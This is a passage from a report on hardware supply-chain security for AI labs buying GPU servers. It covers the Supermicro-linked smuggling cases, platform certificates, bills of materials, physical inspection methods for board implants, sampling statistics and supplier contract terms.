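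Puschner's team also had the design files, which Nvidia doesn't give to customers. Baker and colleagues still list checking a scanned chip against its design as an open research problem. A lab could compare two GPUs instead, but if the change was in the original design, both would have it. Almost no buyer can do this kind of inspection, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

No malicious circuit in a commercial AI accelerator is publicly known. The best-known such claim about any commercial chip dates from 2012, when Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with military uses. They had found an undocumented key that unlocked its protected contents. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied that it was a backdoor and said it was an internal testing function. Nobody disputed that the chip had hidden test features. Most complex chips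 have them because factories need a way to find faulty chips. Nvidia's attestation result shows whether a GPU's debugging functions are switched off, but a buyer can't check whether that covers every test function in the chip.

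## What do serial numbers, certificates and audits prove?

A serial number on a label proves very little about the machine it is attached to, and an audit is weak evidence if the people being inspected control what the auditor sees. A US prosecution unsealed in March 2026 illustrates both problems. A factory parts list that the OEM has signed and tied to a key inside the server is much better evidence, but it covers only parts that can report their identity, and it is reliable only if the factory is honest.

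### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

Federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send AI servers to China without export licenses. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment doesn't name Supermicro, but the company has acknowledged that the case involves people linked to it.

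The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes the alleged route in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. A Southeast Asian company, known only as Company-1, ordered the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

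Prosecutors gave only one figure for servers that reached China, at least $510 million, and it covers just a few weeks in April and May 2025. News reports often put the value of the diverted hardware at about $2.5 billion, but that is the value of the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025.

When the manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummies, or non-working copies, and used some of them for an audit in August 2025. The audit apparently didn't expose the dummies, because some were still in use when the US Department of Commerce inspected that December. Before the Commerce inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes.

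The defendants also allegedly influenced the auditors. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* reports that Sun once sent photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

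Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in March 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes the general account much more credible, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang did.

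Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro. The company announced in August that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, though the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) noted that the company gave few details and that a federal grand jury had demanded documents from it in June.

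### Taiwan's case

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over a separate set of servers containing Nvidia B300 GPUs. One of the nine worked for Nvidia and two for Supermicro. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 servers reached China, most of them through Indonesia, and another 56 never left Taiwan. Supermicro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

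Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold B300 systems only to approved buyers, who had to sign an agreement not to pass them on to sanctioned customers. An order of more than about eight servers also required a visit to the buyer's site. A trading company called Flying Tiger Tech reportedly got onto the approved list and declared that it would install 130 servers in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, an authorized Supermicro distributor placed the order on the company's behalf, so Supermicro dealt with the distributor. Prosecutors called the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorized the release of the GPUs.

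These charges are unproven. In July, Chen (2026) had already reported in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* that Nvidia was responding with stricter checks. An honest lab should expect more questions about who it is and where its servers will go. Its answers will help the seller but won't tell the lab anything about the hardware's condition.

### What labels, photographs and visits can establish

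In both cases, genuine servers allegedly left the proper supply chain. Nobody has accused the defendants of altering servers or sending bad hardware to a lab, but they allegedly faked the same kinds of evidence that labs use. A lab's problem is also harder in one respect, because an altered server, unlike a dummy, still works.

A lab can look up a server's serial number with the OEM. A match shows that the OEM made a server with that number, and the OEM's records may list its original configuration and first buyer, which helps the lab find used machines sold as new. A match doesn't show that the lab's server is the one in the records, since anyone can move or reprint a serial number sticker.

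The BMC also reports a serial number electronically, and the lab should compare it with the label. A mismatch is a good reason to stop and investigate. A match is only slightly better evidence than the label alone, because on many servers an administrator can rewrite the memory that holds the number. Technicians need to do this to restore the number after they replace a main board.

Photographs of a lab's racks leaving the factory, or of the seals on their crates, can help the lab notice damage or a broken seal on arrival. They would help much less against a dishonest supplier, who chooses what to photograph and could photograph a similar server instead of the one it ships.

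Site visits can produce much stronger evidence if the auditor chooses which machines to check and sees them running. The auditors in the New York case were supposed to confirm that thousands of servers were in a warehouse. If one in ten had been missing, an auditor who picked 30 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asked to see those servers would have had a 96% chance of picking at least one missing server. Checking 30 servers chosen by Company-1 would have proved almost nothing. The dummies would have failed if the auditor had also asked to see the selected servers running, since none of them worked.

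A working server could have a false serial number, so turning the machines on isn't enough. A server with a TPM, the standard security chip, can prove that it holds a particular private key by responding to a random number. The auditor should connect to the machine directly, because a reply that arrives over the owner's network could come from the real server in another country.

Insiders can also decide what happens to an auditor's findings. The manufacturer's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and it put holds on shipments, but Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to have the holds removed. A lab that relies on an OEM's internal audit should therefore ask whether the sales department can overrule the auditors.

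A review of paperwork can miss ongoing fraud. According to Gerut, a director who reviewed 11 of Supermicro's export transactions in 2024 found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion. Dates in Liaw's court records indicate that the alleged smuggling was under way at the time. The 11 transactions may not have included any of Company-1's, so even a careful review could have found nothing.

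### How a platform certificate works

A platform certificate identifies a machine by a signed list of its parts rather than by a sticker. NIST's practical guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34; Boyens, Diamond and colleagues, 2022) describes how the manufacturer creates the certificate and how the buyer compares the machine with it, first during acceptance testing and again while the machine is in use. The guide covers computers in general rather than AI servers.

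Dell's version is called Secured Component Verification (SCV). After a worker assembles a server in the factory, software collects the identity of each part, including the serial numbers of the memory modules and drives. The factory puts this list into a certificate and sends it to a hardware security module, a locked-down device that signs the certificate with Dell's private key without revealing the key. The factory then saves the signed certificate in the server's iDRAC, Dell's BMC, and Dell keeps a copy in a central location (Dell Technologies, 2020).

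The signature prevents anyone without Dell's key from editing the list. But someone could copy a genuine certificate onto a different server, so the certificate also has to be tied to one machine. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, maintains the standard format, in which the certificate identifies a key in the server's TPM. The private half of that key never leaves the chip.

On delivery, the buyer's software checks Dell's signature. It then encrypts a random number so that only the TPM named in the certificate can recover it. If the server returns the right number, it contains that TPM. An attacker could move the TPM to another server, since on many models it is a plug-in module, but then the main board's serial number should no longer match the list.

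The software then takes a new inventory and compares it with the original. According to Dell Technologies, it reports either a complete match or a list of the parts that differ. A difference may have a cause other than tampering, such as a rack integrator adding network cards that the lab ordered or replacing a memory module that failed a test. The lab needs a record of each legitimate change, preferably signed by whoever made it, or its staff will get used to dismissing the warnings.

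The comparison depends on an accurate inventory. Much of the information about a server's parts comes through its BMC, and altered BMC firmware could report the factory's parts list even if the server contained different parts. A lab should therefore verify the BMC's firmware first, then run the comparison from its own trusted software rather than from an operating system that arrived on the server.

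Dell's Secured Component Verification (SCV) checks a server against a list of its hardware, so it doesn't replace firmware checks. A server with all its original parts could match the list and still have malicious firmware on its baseboard management controller (BMC). *Dell Technologies Secured Component Verification* (2021), a review by the security firm NCC Group, describes Intel's Boot Guard and AMD's equivalent as useful additional protection.

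### What the OEMs offer

Dell customers have to order SCV with the server because the factory records the parts before shipping it. A certificate created after delivery could only describe what had arrived.

HPE also has platform certificates and a tool for verifying them. Prowess, a consulting firm, compared that tool with Dell's, but Dell published the paper, so the paper is better evidence that both products exist than of which one is better. Dell's certificates follow the Trusted Computing Group's standard, so a lab could in principle check all its suppliers' certificates with one program. It would still have to test that program on each model, since OEMs may name or number the same kind of part differently.

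It is less clear what Supermicro and Lenovo offer for their AI servers in 2026. Lenovo uses Microsoft's Project Odyssey in its factories, so it can record the identities of security chips as it builds servers, but other Lenovo customers may not get those records. Even Dell's and HPE's certificates for ordinary servers may not cover the accelerator board in an eight-GPU model.

A buyer can find out most of what a certificate covers by asking for a sample from the exact model. It should list the main board, the TPM, every drive and network card, and each accelerator by its own serial number. A brochure that promises a "secure supply chain" could mean component records like these, or only physical security such as a locked warehouse.

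### Four attacks

| Attack before delivery | Would the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps a drive | Yes, unless the new drive has a copied identity |
| Someone swaps an accelerator | Only if the certificate lists each accelerator |
| Someone adds a chip that reports no identity | No |
| The factory fits a bad part and records it as correct | No |

A swapped drive is the easiest change to detect, because the replacement reports a serial number that isn't on the list. Comparing serial numbers should catch most careless repairs, as well as a thief who replaced an expensive drive with a cheap one.

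A more skilled attacker could change the replacement's firmware so that it reports the old drive's serial number, or leave the original drive in place and alter its firmware. In both cases, the serial number would match the list. NCC Group concluded that SCV gave strong guarantees about the identity of the system and of certain vital components. It also found that many parts from other companies couldn't prove their identity the way a TPM can, so the software has to accept whatever number they report.

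Parts with their own keys would largely solve this problem. In an Open Compute Project design, the server detects its devices, collects a report on each one's firmware, and checks each device's certificate and signature before accepting it. A replacement drive couldn't pass as the original without the original's private key. The design only helps with parts whose makers support it, so a buyer has to ask about drives, network cards and each other type of part.

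A swapped accelerator matters more to a lab, but it is harder to determine whether SCV covers accelerators. Dell lists the parts that SCV supports on rack, tower and cloud servers, including processors, memory, power supplies, drives, network cards and "PCIe add-on cards". The list doesn't name GPUs separately. A GPU that plugs into an ordinary expansion slot would probably count as an add-on card. The eight GPUs on an HGX board may not count, because they are modules soldered or bolted to a separate board.

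If the certificate leaves out the GPUs, the lab can use Nvidia's attestation to identify each one from a key in the chip, but it also needs a record of which GPUs the factory installed. Without that record, neither Nvidia's check nor Dell's comparison would detect that a new GPU had been swapped for a genuine used one. The lab could ask the OEM for the eight GPUs' identities before shipping and compare them with the attested identities itself, which would take little effort even for a large order.

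A platform certificate can't reveal an added chip that reports no identity. The inventory software queries each known type of part, and a chip that only changes data on a wire doesn't need to respond. Trammell Hudson's experimental implant worked this way, and so did the extra circuit board in one of the counterfeit Cisco switches that F-Secure took apart. The Open Compute Project's design has the same limitation, because the server can only check devices that it has found. But an unexpected network card should appear as an extra item, because it has to identify itself to the server to work.

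A dishonest factory can defeat the certificate because the factory writes the list of parts. If a worker installs an altered network card before the software collects the serial numbers, the list will include the altered card, and the security module will sign it. The module protects Dell's key from theft, but it can't check whether the information it signs is true.

Checking serial numbers against several companies' records makes it harder to substitute counterfeit parts. Nvidia knows which GPUs it made, and a drive maker knows the serial numbers of the drives it sold to Dell. A worker who substituted a counterfeit drive would have to give it a serial number that also appeared in the drive maker's records. Cross-checking wouldn't expose a genuine part that someone had altered, because its serial number would match every company's records.

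Even with these gaps, a certificate reduces the number of people a lab has to worry about. Once the factory has signed the list, warehouse workers, truck drivers and rack integrators can't replace a listed part without forging its identity or creating a mismatch. An attacker who wants to avoid both has to act before the signing, add a component that doesn't report an identity, or attack the firmware.

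### Hardware bills of materials

A hardware bill of materials is a list of the components in a product, usually with each one's maker and part number. It can include individual chips, voltage regulators and connectors, which platform certificates normally leave out. In 2023 CISA published a framework for these lists, with a common way to describe parts and guidance on which details a buyer needs for each purpose.

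A bill of materials normally describes a server model, whereas a platform certificate describes one machine. The bill might show that a main board uses a particular BMC chip from Aspeed, while the certificate would give the serial number of the board in the lab's own server. A lab needs the bill to answer questions about design. If a researcher finds a flaw in a network controller, for example, the lab can search its bills of materials for that part instead of waiting for every OEM to answer.

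An inspector can also compare a board with the bill of materials. An unlisted chip beside the BMC's flash, for example, would need an explanation. But manufacturers often approve several versions of a small component and use whichever is available, so two untampered boards of the same model can look different. The bill is much more useful for inspection if it includes the approved alternatives and shows where each part goes on the board.

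A bill of materials doesn't prove that a server contains the parts listed. The OEM compiles it from its design files and from what its suppliers report, and those suppliers may not know where every part came from. A distributor could deliver a counterfeit voltage regulator under the listed part number. The bill also doesn't show whether someone changed the board after assembly or what firmware is on a component. For the firmware, the lab needs a software bill of materials.

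OEMs have reasons not to hand over complete lists. A competitor could use one to estimate costs or copy a design, and an attacker could use it to find boards with a vulnerable chip. A small buyer may get a list of only the parts that matter most for security, such as the BMC, the flash chips, the network controllers and the root of trust. It would still be useful, since an attacker would probably want to replace or connect to these parts.

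### Country of assembly

Some buyers pay extra for servers assembled in a country they trust. Under the Trade Agreements Act, many US government contracts require products from the United States or an approved list of countries, which includes Taiwan but not China. A product made from foreign parts can qualify if workers in an approved country transform them into something substantially new.

A server can therefore meet the requirement with circuit boards and components from a country that isn't on the list. "Assembled in USA" is a much weaker claim than an unqualified "Made in USA", which US consumer protection rules reserve for goods whose parts and processing are all or virtually all American. An AI server with a GPU from a Taiwanese foundry is unlikely to qualify as "Made in USA".

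OEMs can add further controls. In 2020, HPE introduced a server built by vetted employees at secure sites in the United States. Such a program reduces the number of unknown people who handle the open machine during final assembly, and it puts the assemblers within reach of US courts. It can't remove an alteration made to the main board before assembly, and a vetted employee can still take a bribe.

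A server's country of assembly also doesn't show where it went afterwards or who held it. Many of the servers in the New York case were assembled in the United States before allegedly going through Taiwan, Southeast Asia and a repackaging operation on their way to China. If one later appeared on the second-hand market, a seller could truthfully advertise it as assembled in the United States, but the buyer would still need to know who had held it since then.

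Where a server is assembled matters most to a lab worried about pressure from a particular government. Chinese officials could threaten a factory in Guangzhou more easily than one in Texas or Wisconsin. But the NSA carried out the best-documented tampering with equipment in transit, so a foreign customer might reasonably see an American warehouse as the greater risk. A lab that pays for domestic assembly should ask where the main board and its firmware came from and who handles the finished rack, since the program may cover only the few hours workers spend putting the server together.

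## How likely is physical inspection to find an implant?

Physical inspection will probably find an implant in a large share of a lab's servers if the inspectors have a trustworthy board to compare with. It will probably miss one in only a handful of servers, because it isn't practical for a lab to open and examine every machine. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often any method finds a working implant on an AI server's boards. The available detection rates come from smaller, simpler boards.

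### Photographs

The cheapest method is to photograph a board and compare the picture with one of a golden sample, the engineers' term for a board known to be good. An inspector or a program looks for extra, missing or different parts. A technician first has to open the server and remove the heatsinks and shields that cover much of the board. This does no harm if the technician refits them properly.

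An ordinary camera costs $100 to $5,000 and takes a picture in seconds, according to *The Big Hack Explained*, a review of inspection methods by Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020). A digital microscope costs $500 to $10,000 and takes minutes. It can show individual pins and scratches but covers only a small area, so software has to stitch together many pictures of a large board, and the joins can create false differences. The review treats Bloomberg's disputed story about Supermicro as fact, but its assessment of the equipment doesn't depend on the story being true.

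Software can do the comparison, though its accuracy is uncertain. Mehta and colleagues got promising results from their program in controlled conditions, but much worse results in realistic ones, where lighting, board color and the crowding of parts varied. *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning* (Weiss, 2025) reports over 99% accuracy in less than a second per board. Weiss works for Cybord, an inspection company, and the figure covers many kinds of anomaly, including dirt and misplaced parts. The program's first step located 96% of the components on clean production boards, a rate at which it would miss about 120 parts on a board with 3,000.

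Photographs of both sides of the board would have exposed the extra circuit board in one of the counterfeit Cisco switches. They can't show a part inside the board or underneath a chip, and they don't help if the implant looks like the part it replaced. According to Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation* (2019), the hardware engineer Bunnie Huang has argued that an implant doesn't need to look different from a normal component. Trammell Hudson's proposed implant, a chip disguised as a resistor, would match the golden sample.

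### X-rays

A flat X-ray image shows all the layers of a board on top of one another. Computed tomography (CT) combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional model, which an inspector can study one layer at a time. CT is useful for server boards because many of their chips connect through a grid of solder balls on the underside, where a camera can't photograph them.

Mehta and colleagues list X-ray imaging as taking hours. They give a price of $1,000 to $6,000, which looks too low for a complete CT machine, since they also call 3D X-ray expensive and hard to maintain. The whole examination takes longer. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) estimates days to weeks per device for CT and for methods that take the device apart, so companies use them only on small samples.

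Mark Tehranipoor, who co-wrote the 2020 review, had been more optimistic. In a University of Florida news item (2018), he said that the university's system of optical scans, microscopy and X-rays could have found Bloomberg's alleged chip "in a matter of seconds to minutes". That may be realistic for a part on the surface if the inspector has the correct design to compare with, but searching a whole board for something unknown is a much bigger job.

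Experts also disagree about how well an implant can hide from X-rays. Tarnovsky (2017) claimed in conference slides that "practically nothing can be hidden". In *Stealth Attacks on PCBs*, Kabin, Schaeffner and colleagues (2024) tried hiding bare chips inside a circuit board and under a chip package, then took optical and X-ray pictures. They concluded that such changes were feasible and "extremely hard to detect if done thoroughly". Their evidence is better because they ran the experiment, but the chips they hid were non-functional, and a working implant would also need connections, which might reveal it. Both views could be partly right, since an implant can be visible in an X-ray without the inspector recognizing it.

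Large objects are harder to scan in detail because they have to be farther from the X-ray source. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes a scan of an older Nvidia GPU, the P100, at a resolution of 0.7 micrometers. Even that scan was too coarse to show the fine wiring in the interposer, the silicon layer that connects the GPU to its memory. In the paper's simulation of a factory inspection line, the resolution was about 7 micrometers. That is fine enough to show an added chip a millimeter wide, but not a small change inside a GPU's package.

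Laboratory scans of chips are getting faster. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes imaging part of an integrated circuit in just over 10 hours, compared with 210 hours in earlier work, and reports that two hours of data would have been enough. However, a server contains many integrated circuits, and this scan covered only part of one.

Manufacturers can already buy some of the necessary equipment. Omron's *How to Achieve Next-Level Clarity for Complex GenAI Server Boards* (2026) advertises 3D X-ray inspection for AI server boards, where heatsinks and shields cover many of the connections. Factories use such machines to find bad connections rather than implants, but a lab could ask its manufacturer to scan a few boards that the lab picks and to keep the images.

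X-rays can inspect hardware without cutting or opening it, but a high enough dose can damage memory chips. SMT007 Magazine (2025) describes a test in which engineers exposed memory to X-rays and then ran diagnostic software to look for errors. A lab should ask about the dose before scanning servers it intends to use.

### Measuring the board's power network

Every chip on a board gets its power through a network of copper layers, voltage regulators and capacitors. An added chip that draws power from this network slightly changes the network's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) used this effect in *PDNPulse* to look for altered boards.

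The team switched each board off, touched probes to several points on its power network and measured the impedance at 1,024 frequencies between 300 kilohertz and 3 gigahertz. Software then compared the resulting curves with those of genuine boards and flagged any board that differed by more than the normal variation between genuine ones. The method doesn't damage the board. The probes cost about $20 each, but they plug into a vector network analyzer, a much more expensive laboratory instrument.

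The team tested 76 boards of seven designs:

| Board | Difference from the genuine version | Boards tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom two-layer board | Three additions, including a microcontroller | 4 | All found, no false alarms |
| Arduino Due, a hobbyist computer | Three malicious circuits | 10 | All found, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z1 development board | Recycled main chip | 5 | All found, no false alarms |
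| PYNQ-Z2 development board | Recycled main chip | 5 | Errors when using a single threshold |
| MSI desktop motherboard | One different transistor | 7 | All found, no false alarms |
| Intel network card | Counterfeit card | 6 | All found, no false alarms |
| Arduino Uno | Copies from two other makers | 39 | All found, no false alarms |

These results are impressive, but most of the samples were tiny. Five of the ten Arduino Due boards had malicious circuits, and the method found all five. A method that finds only 55% of such boards would still find all five about one time in twenty. Accuracy on the Arduino Due also varied with the number of measurement points. It ranged from 62% to 91% with one point, depending on where the point was, and reached 100% with four.

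None of the seven was a server board. The closest was the desktop motherboard, which has six layers and hundreds of components, but the team didn't add an implant to it. Instead, they compared boards from two of MSI's own production lines, which used different transistors in one place, and treated one line as counterfeit. The method told them apart, but in ordinary use it would have raised a false alarm about a legitimate motherboard.

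Similarly, some genuine PYNQ-Z2 boards whose main chips had different production dates differed more from each other than from a board with a recycled chip. Zhu and colleagues recommend collecting reference measurements from every batch, which requires the buyer to have genuine boards from each one.

Server boards would probably be harder to check. In a simulation, the team hid a microcontroller among the capacitors that steady the power supply. Measuring from one point elsewhere on the power network gave at best 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Measuring between points on either side of the microcontroller worked better, but doubling the number of capacitors reduced accuracy again. The team acknowledges that this makes large, high-performance boards more difficult, and an AI server's boards need a great many capacitors.

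The method can also miss an implant that isn't connected to the power network, such as a chip powered by a battery or by data signals. The team wrote that nobody had reported attacks using such chips, but Hudson had already proposed an implant that would take its power from a data wire. PDNPulse also isn't meant to find changes inside a chip, or malicious code written to an ordinary flash chip.

More recent electrical methods are designed for other targets. Thummala and colleagues record a microcontroller's power use while it runs a standard program, then look for unusual patterns. This could be a quick first check on small chips, but a buyer receives those chips already soldered to a board. *ChipletQuake* (2025) puts the impedance sensor on the chip itself, so a buyer would need the chip designer's cooperation.

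Researchers have also detected tampering in a running rack server by monitoring radio waves inside its case, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025). This method could reveal that someone opened or changed a server after the first measurement, but an implant installed at the factory would already be part of the baseline used for comparison.

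### Finding a board to trust

All three main methods work best with a trustworthy reference, which a buyer usually doesn't have. The OEM has the design files and can choose a board it has examined closely as the reference. Mehta and colleagues note that end users often have only the board they want to check.

A reference server from the same factory may have the same implant. A lab could buy a server of the same model through an unrelated reseller, preferably from an earlier batch, so that an attacker targeting the lab would have had no reason to alter it. It could also pay a specialist to take one board apart and explain every component. The OEM's list of approved substitute parts would help explain harmless differences.

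The lab can also compare its own servers with one another. This can reveal an implant if an attacker altered only a few of them, but not if the attacker altered the whole production run, because every server would then look the same. Weiss's software has the same weakness. It learns normal variation from 20 to 100 reference boards, so if all of those had the implant, it would treat the implant as normal.

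Changes made in transit are easier to check for because the lab can compare the board with earlier photographs of it. The manufacturer photographs both sides before closing the case and sends the pictures to the lab separately. The lab then takes its own when the board arrives. This doesn't protect against a dishonest manufacturer, but a truck driver or warehouse worker who tampers with the board can't change the manufacturer's pictures.

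In *SoK*, a later and more cautious paper about the whole field, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) point out that researchers usually test each method on examples they chose themselves. The results are therefore hard to compare and don't show how well a method would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

### How many servers to inspect

Suppose a lab has N servers, an attacker has altered k of them, and the lab inspects n chosen at random. Inspecting an altered server reveals the implant with probability s. The chance that the lab picks a given altered server and finds its implant is sn/N, so the chance of finding at least one implant is about 1 − (1 − sn/N)^k.

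A lab with 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 eight-accelerator servers. If the inspection never misses an implant (s = 1), the formula gives these results:

| Altered servers | Chance of a find from 100 inspections | Chance of a find from 300 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 11,875 |
| 12 | 9% | 25% | About 2,760 |
| 125 | 63% | 95% | About 300 |
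| 1,250 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | About 30 |

A few hundred inspections are therefore enough to expose a production run in which at least one server in a hundred has an implant. The same is true for a larger lab, because the result depends mainly on the share of servers altered. But an attacker who needs to alter only one server or a dozen will probably escape detection, and a larger order makes those servers even harder to find.

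No real method finds every implant. If the method finds 80% of them (s = 0.8), the lab has to inspect about 3,450 servers instead of 2,760 to have a 95% chance of catching an attacker who altered 12. If only one server was altered, the lab can't reach 95%, because inspecting all 12,500 gives it only an 80% chance.

The slower inspection methods aren't practical for thousands of servers. At two hours per server, one X-ray machine running nonstop would take 230 days to scan 2,760 servers. If one normal server in a hundred looked suspicious, the lab would also have about 28 false alarms to investigate, each of which might take days.

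A lab can do better by choosing machines according to their role and origin. It may be worth inspecting every management server and main network switch, since these are attractive targets and there are probably far fewer of them than GPU servers. The lab should also inspect some servers from every production batch and delivery route. If someone altered half the servers in a batch, inspecting five from that batch would give a 97% chance of including at least one altered server.

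### Deterrence

Inspections can also discourage an attacker, who doesn't know which servers the lab will open. If the lab finds one implant, the attacker could lose all the others, because the lab would then know what to look for and could warn other buyers. If an attacker altered 12 servers, only 100 perfect inspections would have a 9% chance of finding at least one of them. A contract manufacturer with a business to protect might find that risk unacceptable, but a spy agency might accept it, particularly if nobody could trace the implant back to it. There seems to be no good evidence on how much inspections deter either.

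Inspection deters suppliers only if the lab itself chooses which servers to inspect, after delivery, and doesn't tell the supplier its choice in advance. In the New York smuggling case, the people being audited allegedly controlled what the auditors saw. The lab should still tell suppliers that it inspects servers, since a secret program can't deter anyone. A lab that can't afford thorough inspections on its own might share the cost with other buyers of the same model.

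An attacker could respond by altering fewer servers. If the lab inspects 300 servers, altering one instead of 125 cuts the chance of discovery from 95% to 2.4%. The attacker could also change only the firmware, which would not show up in a photograph or an X-ray.

Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend starting with cryptographic protections, such as signature checks and encrypted connections between chips, and using physical inspection for what those can't cover. They reviewed more than 50 attacks on circuit boards and concluded that good design could have prevented most of them. A signature check can reject altered firmware no matter how small or well hidden the implant is. But the chip in the counterfeit Cisco switch got past such a check, and Hudson's implant could too.

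Physical inspection is still necessary for implants that don't change any code or data, such as an added radio that only listens or a part designed to damage the power supply.

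## What can a buyer smaller than a cloud company do?

A lab that orders 1,000 servers can make it much harder for tampered hardware to leak the lab's model weights, mostly by restricting what the servers can connect to after they arrive. It can also check every accelerator's identity automatically and get some useful promises from its supplier. It can't rule out a well-made implant in one or two machines, and spending more on inspection wouldn't help much.

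The order is large enough to pay for some checking. When the smuggler Alan Hao Hsu bought eight-GPU boards from Lenovo, they cost about $185,000 each. A thousand boards would therefore cost $185 million, not counting the rest of each server, and one percent of that would pay for several engineers and some laboratory time. But xAI's first Colossus site had the equivalent of 27,500 such servers, so this lab is a minor customer for Nvidia, though a welcome one for an OEM. The lab has most of its bargaining power before it signs the order.

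### Before the order

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), NIST's general guide to supply chain security, also known as SP 800-161, is a good checklist for this stage. It recommends evaluating a supplier before awarding the contract and researching that supplier's own suppliers. For servers, the lab should find out who designs the main board, who fills the racks, whose BMC firmware the servers run, and how long the OEM took to fix its last few serious flaws. These checks can help the lab avoid a company that neglects its firmware, but they won't reveal a dishonest worker at a careful company.

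The contract can then also cover subcontractors the lab doesn't deal with directly. A promise from the OEM doesn't bind the company that fills the racks unless the OEM passes it on, so Boyens and colleagues recommend that main contractors impose the buyer's security requirements on their subcontractors. This matters most for the rack integrator, whose staff handle the open machines and have administrator access to every BMC. If the OEM hires the integrator and the freight company for this order, it can realistically agree to terms for them. A factory that makes the same board for dozens of customers is much less likely to change its routine for 1,000 servers. Even a good clause can only discourage tampering and let the lab sue if it happens.

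Terms on firmware support deal with known flaws rather than tampering. The OEM should commit to providing security fixes for the exact models for as long as the lab expects to run them, with a deadline for critical fixes. Without such a clause, the lab could have to ask for each fix, as owners of many older Supermicro boards must for the October 2026 UEFI flaw.

A breach notice clause requires the supplier to tell the lab, within a stated number of days, if an intruder gets into its factory systems, its update site or the system that holds its signing keys. This is one of the few defenses against malicious firmware with a valid signature, which the lab's own checks would accept. The clause only helps once the supplier notices the intruder. Boyens and colleagues also want suppliers to have similar agreements with the companies they depend on. Otherwise, a lab with Dell or Lenovo servers might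 learn from the news that a shared firmware supplier had been broken into.

The contract should also list the evidence that arrives with the servers, including platform certificates and the identities of the eight GPUs in each machine. The lab also needs written permission to open servers without losing the warranty, and it should hold back part of the payment until the servers pass its acceptance tests. If a financing company will own the servers, it signs the purchase order, so the lab has to get these terms into both the lease and the order.

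Some suppliers will refuse a buyer's requirements, and Boyens and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier may be unable to adapt to them. They suggest writing a minimum acceptable standard into the agreement when a supplier won't be open about how it handles incidents.

### Independent firmware reviews

A lab of this size can't review the source code of its servers' firmware, because the makers rarely show it to customers. Under the Open Compute Project's SAFE program, an approved outside firm reviews it instead. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson describe the process from the reviewer's side in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (2025). They work for NCC Group, which sells these reviews.

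The reviewer starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack the device and how. The maker provides technical documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. A Scope 1 review looks for flaws that would let an attacker take over a component. Scope 2 also covers how parts of the device trust one another. In one device, NCC Group found that the boundary between the main system and a new protected environment was so unclear that one could attack the other.

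Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power at the right moment so that it skips a check. NCC Group recently tried this on a device's main chip and quickly showed that an attacker could plausibly get past its startup checks.

The maker then fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests the fixes and lists any remaining flaws in a short public report. The review has no pass or fail result, so a maker can publish a report with open flaws and still describe the product as endorsed. The buyer therefore has to read the report. The maker decides whether to publish the report, but a reviewer who didn't get enough information can refuse to issue one.

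Each endorsement covers one firmware version on one product. The public report includes a hash of the firmware the reviewer examined, which the lab can compare with the hash of the firmware on its servers. If the OEM has released three updates since then, the review is little help in judging the newest code.

A buyer also needs to know which edition of the firmware was reviewed. In 2024, AMI completed SAFE reviews of the Community Editions of Aptio and MegaRAC, the open-source versions of its UEFI and BMC firmware. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed the MegaRAC flaw with the maximum severity score, in firmware that OEMs were shipping. A buyer who had heard only that "MegaRAC" had a SAFE review could easily have assumed that the review covered the OEM firmware.

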